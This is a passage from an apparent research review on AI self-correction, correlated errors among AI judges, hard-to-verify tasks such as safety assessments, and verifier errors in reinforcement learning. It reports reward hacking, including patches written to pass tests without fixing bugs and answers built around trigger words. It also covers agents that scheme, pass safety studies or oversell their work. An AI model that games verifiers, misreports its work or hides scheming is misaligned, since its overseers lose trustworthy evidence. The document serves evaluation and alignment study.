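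One remedy is to revise selectively. Zhang trained a predictor to determine from the first answer whether the model should revise it. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% with its first answers, 72% when it always revised, and 86% when the predictor selected which answers to revise. In another case, the predictor blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56% to 84%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The predictor also learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so even this method relied on outside information during training.

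### Whose error is it?

Part of the difficulty may be that models treat their own statements differently from those that come from other sources. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the statement word for word in a message labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory.

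Qwen2.5-72B flagged an error in 17% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70% when a copy appeared as a stored memory. Presenting a copy as a memory raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Repeating the error inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

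The models were better at arithmetic than these figures suggest. They often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one, and relabelling made little difference to their final answers. A correct final answer may be all the user needs, but an unflagged wrong figure in an agent's notes can mislead whoever uses them next. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B was given problems it had previously solved correctly. It adopted a false value in about 83% of cases when the value appeared in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from an outside message. This resistance to outside messages was fragile, since one sentence telling the model to treat the message as true raised that rate to 70%.

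Each combination involved only about 30 problems, which the researchers chose because the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted. They also knew which statement to relabel, whereas an agent in real use would first have to find it. Some reasoning models may not need the relabeling. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the error every time, however it was labeled.

### Training a model to correct itself

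If models flag other people's errors more readily than their own, training might close the gap. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several attempts, including SCoRe (2024) and S²R (2025), which both used reinforcement learning. It concludes that this training works because of outcome feedback, a signal about whether the result was right. Training on examples of good corrections was less effective.

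Learning to judge answers can also help a model produce them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct also became better at solving problems. The reward came from an automatic comparison with reference answers.

This brings the two positions closer together, since a trained model can correct itself in use without a verifier but learned to do so with the help of one. How far the skill extends beyond the kinds of problem that had reference answers is a separate question. *CoVerRL* (2026) attempts to teach self-correction without any labelled answers, and notes that few researchers have tried.

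### Do judges make independent errors?

The case for voting depends on errors being independent, or at least on different voters making different mistakes. This seems plausible for a panel of models from several companies, and developers often use such panels to judge other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

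Kohli measured independence with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel's number of effective votes falls from the full number of judges when φ = 0 to one when φ = 1. The nine models had φ = 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

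The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one.

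Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of the sentences too. But panels of people had about twice as many effective votes as the models. The models also had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two replies, where each pair has a definite answer.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are still correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels of model judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

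| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six plus the five smaller models | 11 | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The strong models' errors had little correlation with the weak models' errors, so mixing them produced the highest number of effective votes, a measure of how much independent evidence a panel provides. The mixed panel was not the most accurate here, because the weaker judges were wrong more often. It was the most accurate on a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the strong models had less of an advantage. Hossain and colleagues stress that the number of effective votes doesn't predict a panel's accuracy.

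These findings fit with the success on Towers of Hanoi if the two cases involve different kinds of error. GPT-4.1-mini's wrong moves were mostly random slips, which rarely happen twice in the same place, so internal checking can remove them at almost any scale. Judges that agree on a wrong answer more likely share a misunderstanding, and adding judges only repeats it. Internal checking is much less effective against these shared errors, but it can still help people decide which answers to examine. In Kohli's main test, accuracy was 63% on items where at least one judge dissented, so disagreement is a good reason to bring in an outside check, though agreement is a weaker reason to skip one.

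### When correct feedback is not enough

An outside check helps only if the model can act on the result. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts under simple rules, such as using an exact number of words or placing certain words in certain positions. After each draft, a program correctly listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

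Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success did not depend on size alone. Llama 3.1 8B met the exact-length rules in 79% of cases, compared with 30% for Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of up to 14 billion parameters revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was at least 42 percentage points higher in every comparison, so poor first drafts do not explain the other models' lower scores.

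Failing models often repeated an earlier draft word for word, even though the program had already listed its faults. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback. This changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, but it did not reliably improve their final success.

Claude Opus 5 also succeeded 99% of the time, so this limit has almost disappeared for the strongest models on tasks of this kind. But the program's feedback specified exactly what was wrong, including how many words to add or cut. A failing software test or a rejected proof usually gives far less guidance about what to change.

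## The case that the most important work has no external verifier

Some researchers think that much of the most important work has no external verifier. A program can count the words in a text quickly and reliably, but nothing comparable can check a company's ten-year plan or a claim that a new AI system is safe to release. If these researchers are right, external verification could make models very good at checkable work while errors still build up in the rest.

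### What makes a task checkable

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known account of how tasks differ in how hard they are to check in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, published in July 2025. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. For example, it would take years to find out whether eating only bison and broccoli is good for most people.

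Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
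- Graded reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

Reinforcement learning works well under roughly these conditions. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score best, has made progress on problems like this. The diet fails the speed condition, and probably the noise condition too, because so much else affects people's health.

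*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates the effect of verifier noise in a simple case. Suppose someone generates N answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. If the verifier's scores have correlation ρ with true quality, the expected gain over a random answer is ρ times the gain from a perfect verifier. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 therefore gets half the possible gain regardless of N, and a simulation with 4,096 answers confirmed this. The formula covers only random noise, but a model that trains against a noisy score for long enough may learn to raise the score without improving quality.

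People can make some tasks easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a maths competition easy to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. But someone has to know what a right answer looks like before they can write the key or the tests.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that fails those conditions would struggle to become popular. That leaves few uncheckable tasks for comparison. The law is still plausible, because it is hard to train a model on a task when nobody can give it feedback.

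### Is checking usually easier than doing?

A missing automatic verifier would matter less if people could judge the work themselves. But in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that judging work is not, in general, easier than producing it. Many people assume that it is, partly because of computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. But NP contains only problems with easy checks, so it can't be used to show how common such problems are.

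Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work can avoid the hard cases. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets a baffling one can ask for one that obviously halts. Christiano also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

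Wentworth answered that sending work back offers little protection against an adversary, who will try to produce work that seems fine to the checker but isn't. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem.

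Christiano accepted that some checking is very hard. It is extremely difficult to tell whether a large program is secure, because a defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But if an AI reports a specific security hole, it can prove the hole exists by carrying out the attack. People could therefore use one AI to look for flaws in another's work and check only what it reports.

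This is a good answer for flaws that somebody finds, but confirming a reported flaw does not confirm that there are no others. A commenter on the same post asked how anyone would know when to stop looking. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 papers and had several AI systems review them. All the systems struggled to notice when something that should have been in a paper was missing, and there were seven errors that none of them found. In a similar test by a group at the University of Chicago, the best setup found 71.6% of the errors. That rate would be useful for improving a paper but poor for certifying it. Planted errors may also differ from those researchers make naturally.

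The two sides also disagree about what the lack of dramatic counterexamples means. Wentworth argues that people would mostly fail to notice work whose flaws are too hard to recognise, so it could be common without anyone knowing. Christiano suggests looking at cases where a flaw is eventually discovered, such as software that someone later breaks into, and measuring how much time and expertise it takes to recognise the flaw. In some results he had looked at from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

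Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that most things in an ordinary house have flaws the owner would have paid to avoid but did not know to look for, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. One reader replied that people still gain enormously from relying on others' work instead of making everything themselves. Both points can be true, since a fridge with a hidden flaw still keeps food cold. The reply applies to delegated safety research only if hidden flaws there would be as harmless.

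Christiano's strategy of sending unclear work back also works only if a clear version exists. Many programs obviously halt, and many piles of sand are tall, but nobody yet knows whether it is possible to build a highly capable AI that is obviously safe.

### How the available checks differ between fields

Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, they can measure progress with a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Most sciences rely on experiments, predictions and mathematical proof, which take more interpretation but have a strong record. People evaluate what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it, and their disagreements can last for centuries.

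| Field | Verifier available | Time to a verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker, or expert reviewers | Seconds to hours for software, often months for reviewers | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software | Tests, then real use | Seconds for tests, months or years for real use | Inputs nobody tried, security holes |
| Laboratory science | Experiments, and repeats by other groups | Days to years | Whether the experiment measured what the researchers thought |
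| Medicine | Clinical trials | Usually years | Rare or late side effects, patients unlike those in the trial |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Until the event | Whether a single forecast was skilful or lucky |
| History | Documents, objects, scientific dating | Minutes for a quotation, possibly never for a theory | People and events that left no record |
| Law | Statutes, earlier cases, court rulings | Minutes for a citation, years for a ruling | Whether the ruling was right, advice that never reaches a court |
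| Strategy | The outcome | Months to decades | What another plan would have achieved |
| Ethics | No agreed verifier, only argument | No fixed end | Errors that everyone in the debate shares |
| Judgements that an AI system is safe | Tests of related behaviour, then deployment | Hours to weeks for tests, perhaps too late for deployment | Behaviour that appears only outside the tests |

Most fields mix work that is easy to check with work that is not. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, but must use judgement to decide whether it supports the argument. Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models could find such mismatches. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8% on a measure that falls both when a model misses real mismatches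 and when it reports false ones.

Experiments also can't show researchers that they are missing an idea. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter described finding two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. One was about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both numbers. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment had measured how quickly the chemical cleared the gap between cells, rather than how quickly cells took it back up. Carlsmith replied that further experiments could probably test that explanation. But someone had to think of the explanation before anyone could test it.

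### Why AI safety is hard to measure

Safety judgements are at the bottom of the table because Bowkis and colleagues see problems with them beyond ordinary difficulty. They contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, where experts reliably agree on the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training a model on human approval on these tasks will teach it to make the errors that people approve of.

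Alignment research has many tasks with no external verifier because nobody can measure its goal directly. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, testing it on a benchmark and adjusting, but they cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would. They have to rely on measurable proxies, such as honesty tests, signals read from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. No test settles how well good results on these proxies predict what a more powerful model will do in the real world, so someone has to judge.

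Combining the results is another fuzzy task. Many sound studies can together give false confidence if they share a wrong assumption. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective, and they run ten studies. A safe agent always passes a study, while a scheming one passes half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and ten passes lower the probability that the agent is scheming to about 0.02%.

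Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every time. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

Ten passes now reduce the suspicion only to about 2.5%, a hundred times the earlier figure. More studies barely help, because the suspicion can't fall below 2.4% while they all share the assumption. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues compared this with banks' pre-2008 models for pricing bundles of mortgages. The banks had estimated how defaults were correlated from years in which house prices only rose, so many separate calculations failed together when prices fell.

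Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Models make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
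- Copies of one model share the same weights and training, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, which adds hidden connections between results and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- Future models may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

Some evidence already supports the first two reasons. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of their unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would have accepted almost all of them. Models also often oversell unfinished work, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The other reasons are partly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI research might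 contain more errors than human research after review, but they do not measure this.

They expect errors to spread further once agents design the measures of alignment as well as trying to improve on them. A flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it. When each agent helps to assess its successor, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge the successor's own safety research. Risk accumulates even if every assessment is accurate. If ten agents in a row are each correctly assessed as having a 1% risk of scheming, the chance that at least one of them is scheming is almost 10%.

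### Human science progressed with weak checks

Scientists have often made progress despite judging badly. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. This example is a reason for caution about Wei's first condition, which is called objective truth but requires only that everyone agree. Physicists corrected the error after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated attempts usually correct such errors, but say that repetition works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with confidence.

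Science also depends on different people making different mistakes. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* (2025), an essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic, argues that separate research groups catch one another's errors because they work independently. A field staffed by copies of one model would lose much of that protection. Kohli found that models from different companies also make correlated errors, so using several of them would help less than one might hope.

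The more basic limit is that a wrong safety assessment may lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone corrects the error, whereas physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without comparable harm.

### Large questions have checkable parts

Even if nobody can check a whole project, people can often check parts of it. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that agents could create checks for smaller problems as they work. Leike makes a similar case for alignment research, much of which already has measurable goals. At Anthropic, one AI agent puts a model into situations that might tempt it to misbehave, and another model scores what it does. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but says it guided real improvements during 2025.

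Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten failures in small models, including deception, leaking private information and deferring to users' false beliefs. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For all ten, the top-ranked method also improved the score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

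AI can already do useful alignment research when someone supplies a good measure. The measure has to be broad, because methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents without a score to improve. The benchmarks that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used are also proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

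Breaking a safety assessment into parts does not remove the need for judgement. Experts may disagree about one part, such as how far results from a weak model apply to a strong one, as much as they disagree about the whole. Combining the parts is also difficult. In AI debate, a proposed method in which two models argue before a human judge, the judge may need to examine only one disputed step, because a single false step defeats a deductive argument. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain and correlated findings, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way of doing this. Developers could also train models on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but confirming that it had would require the external check that the harder tasks lack. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even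 though much of its research that year on human oversight of difficult work focused on them.

One engineer who replied to Bowkis and colleagues thinks they overstate the problem. Engineers who test physical systems can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and they can turn each new failure into a routine test. This could reduce how much depends on judgement, but someone still has to decide which situations are relevant. Another reader recalled that aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Researchers from outside the engineering teams had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing.

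### People can discount what they cannot check

Poor evidence might make people cautious instead of overconfident. Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues predicts that researchers will know AI-written work contains errors and give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change researchers' minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones would. On this view, hard-to-check work mainly wastes effort, and disasters are less likely than Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

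This seems likely for people who have time to be careful. But the right discount depends on how correlated the errors are, which nobody can easily check. In the ten-study example, a researcher who ignored half of the studies and treated the rest as independent would put the risk at about 0.8%, still only a third of the true figure. Caution also has a drawback if safety research falls behind the research that makes models more capable, because developers will then have more powerful systems and no better evidence about them.

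### When waiting for the truth is not safe

Much work that nobody can check today becomes checkable later. An election shows whether a forecast was right, and a business plan makes or loses money. Developers can use such results to train models and to learn which models to trust. Sometimes they don't have to wait. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends, which provides difficult judgements with known answers.

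If each verdict takes six months, a model gets two rounds of feedback a year, while a program can mark thousands of answers in a minute. The outcome may also not show who made the mistake. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their jobs correctly. If it fails, each of them knows that something went wrong but not whether their own work was at fault.

These problems slow learning down, but they don't make it dangerous. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute describes a more serious one in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Feedback is often either direct but risky or safe but indirect. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on people. Research that makes AI more capable or profitable has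 many intermediate steps. A company can try an idea on a benchmark, then in a product, and lose only money if it fails. Alignment may have no such steps near the end, since the direct test is to build a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

Medical researchers face a similar problem and try a drug on a few volunteers first, which works because the volunteers' bodies resemble those of later patients. Developers can likewise release an AI system gradually and watch for trouble. That will catch many errors, but a system with little power may behave differently from one that could resist correction, and a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until it could resist.

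Leike thinks people can avoid most of this danger because they do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they have reason to trust, and they will still be able to understand its work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that ordinary experiments can get them to such an AI, but he expects that going from there to superintelligence will require ideas that no experiment can immediately test. Griffin thinks much depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

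## What tests, answer keys and rubrics reward when they are wrong

Many tasks have an automatic verifier, but training on its verdicts also reinforces the wrong answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find a kind of wrong answer it accepts and keep producing it.

### Answer keys

In answer matching, a program extracts the model's final answer and tidies its formatting. It then compares the answer with the reference as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions, using software that tests whether the two are equal.

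These programs mostly err by rejecting right answers. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject about 7–14% of right answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. On general science questions they reject 42–65% of right answers, probably because the answers are often phrases that can be worded in many ways. The rejection rate also depends on the program's settings. Xin (2026) tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%.

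An answer key can also be wrong or incomplete. Zhu and Kang (2026) collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad reference answers, but 16.4% of them were right.

A checker accepts wrong answers if it tests only part of the task. Helff and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that ask for a general rule behind some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label, and trained models often listed the labels without finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

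### Tests

Nobody can test a program on every input, so tests tend to accept some incorrect programs. HumanEval is a popular set of programming exercises. Expanding its tests 80-fold lowered models' success rates by up to 19–29%.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, corrected and extended that November), Rajan measured how easily wrong code can pass tests. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with the fix the project adopted. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without solving the problem. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed and behaved differently from the project's fix on the same inputs.

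When shown part of the correct fix, Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found them for 32.0%. A different result is not always wrong, and counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates with the fix in view to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The rates therefore depend on which model looks for exploits, what it can see and what counts as an exploit, as well as on the tests.

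An attacker is trying to cheat, so its success rate does not show how many wrong patches pass in ordinary use. To estimate this, Rajan examined the agent runs used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Researchers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Of the 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged about a third of these, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes, and most of the others to be harmless variations. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a sample from a third. No person labelled these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but all three datasets contained some wrong code that had passed the tests.

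Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Tests written by models often have this fault. When Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those that ran to a verdict rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not simply on whether it is an answer key or a test.

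### AI judges and rubrics

An AI judge, often given a reference answer, can recognise a right answer in an unexpected form, but it also tends to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some AI judges are stricter. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

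Open-ended questions in fields such as medicine often have no single right answer. Developers can instead give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. The reward is the total weight of the good features the judge finds and the faults it does not find, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing the warning signs, and 2 for not naming an unsafe drug. An answer that advises urgent care, does not list the warning signs and names no unsafe drug earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly decides that a vague remark covers the warning signs, the reward rises to 1.

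*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of possible judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical questions, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly credited a criterion and 6.8% wrongly denied one. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the stronger models on about 92% of criteria in both fields, but it costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weaker judges.

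### How much of the signal survives

A single number summarises how much an imperfect verifier can teach. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, scores each answer against the average for its group. If a share s of the answers is right, the average reward is s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, which equals a + sJ. So on average a right answer scores

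(1 − b) − (a + sJ) = (1 − s)J,

and a wrong one scores a − (a + sJ) = −sJ. With a perfect verifier the scores would be 1 − s and −s, so the errors multiply the signal by J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the scores but not their sign. If J is positive, training favours right answers. If J is zero, it favours neither, and if J is negative, it favours wrong ones.

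Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. It rewards 32 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 84% of the rewarded answers are right. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.7. If the model then learns to write wrong answers that the same verifier accepts 90% of the time, the verifier rewards 32 right answers and 54 wrong ones. Only 37% of the rewarded answers are right, and J falls to −0.1.

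Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies over a whole training run. If w is the share of a model's answers to a problem that are wrong, it changes over time as

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model sometimes solves the problem, any positive J eventually brings w down to zero. In theory, then, errors of this kind slow learning without changing where it ends.

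Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
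| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, with a collapse once J is negative. But training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the runs with a positive J would all have ended at the same accuracy. The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, probably because most of the model's answers were wrong at the start. With 70% false positives, about five in six of the first rewards went to wrong answers, while with only false negatives every reward went to a right one.

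### When errors are random

The formula assumes that errors are random, meaning the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. A model cannot learn to cause such errors, and training can tolerate many of them. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a maths training set, which lowers J to 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped.

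In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4 at that noise level, so the theory predicts only slower learning. How much noise a model can tolerate therefore depends on more than J. Details of the training method also matter. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), who used different settings, found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points.

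The most encouraging results need some caution, because Qwen models can improve on MATH-500 even when the reward contains no information. Training the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Some researchers think the model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Others think the training method strengthened useful habits the model already had. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

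Errors do more harm when they match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Correcting for a known error rate did not help, because the usual correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the question.

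### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Exploitable errors are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always work out the right answer. They started with a perfect verifier, added one kind of error at a time, and trained a new copy of the model with each. The table gives their results for Qwen3-1.7B, which got 20.6% of the sums right before training.

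| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain polite word | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain programming word | 0.6% |

The two words had very different effects because the model learned the whole style of answer in which each word tended to appear, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. The polite word came with ordinary step-by-step working, which was often right. But once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them received the full reward, so training did little to improve the model further. With the programming word, the model wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output. Training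 rewarded this behaviour, which replaced the real arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measured the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They used a perfect verifier to score answers containing the trigger against the other answers to the same question, then averaged the scores. A positive result means answers with the trigger are better than average. They trained separate models with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and caused accuracy to level off too low if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded out before they could do harm.

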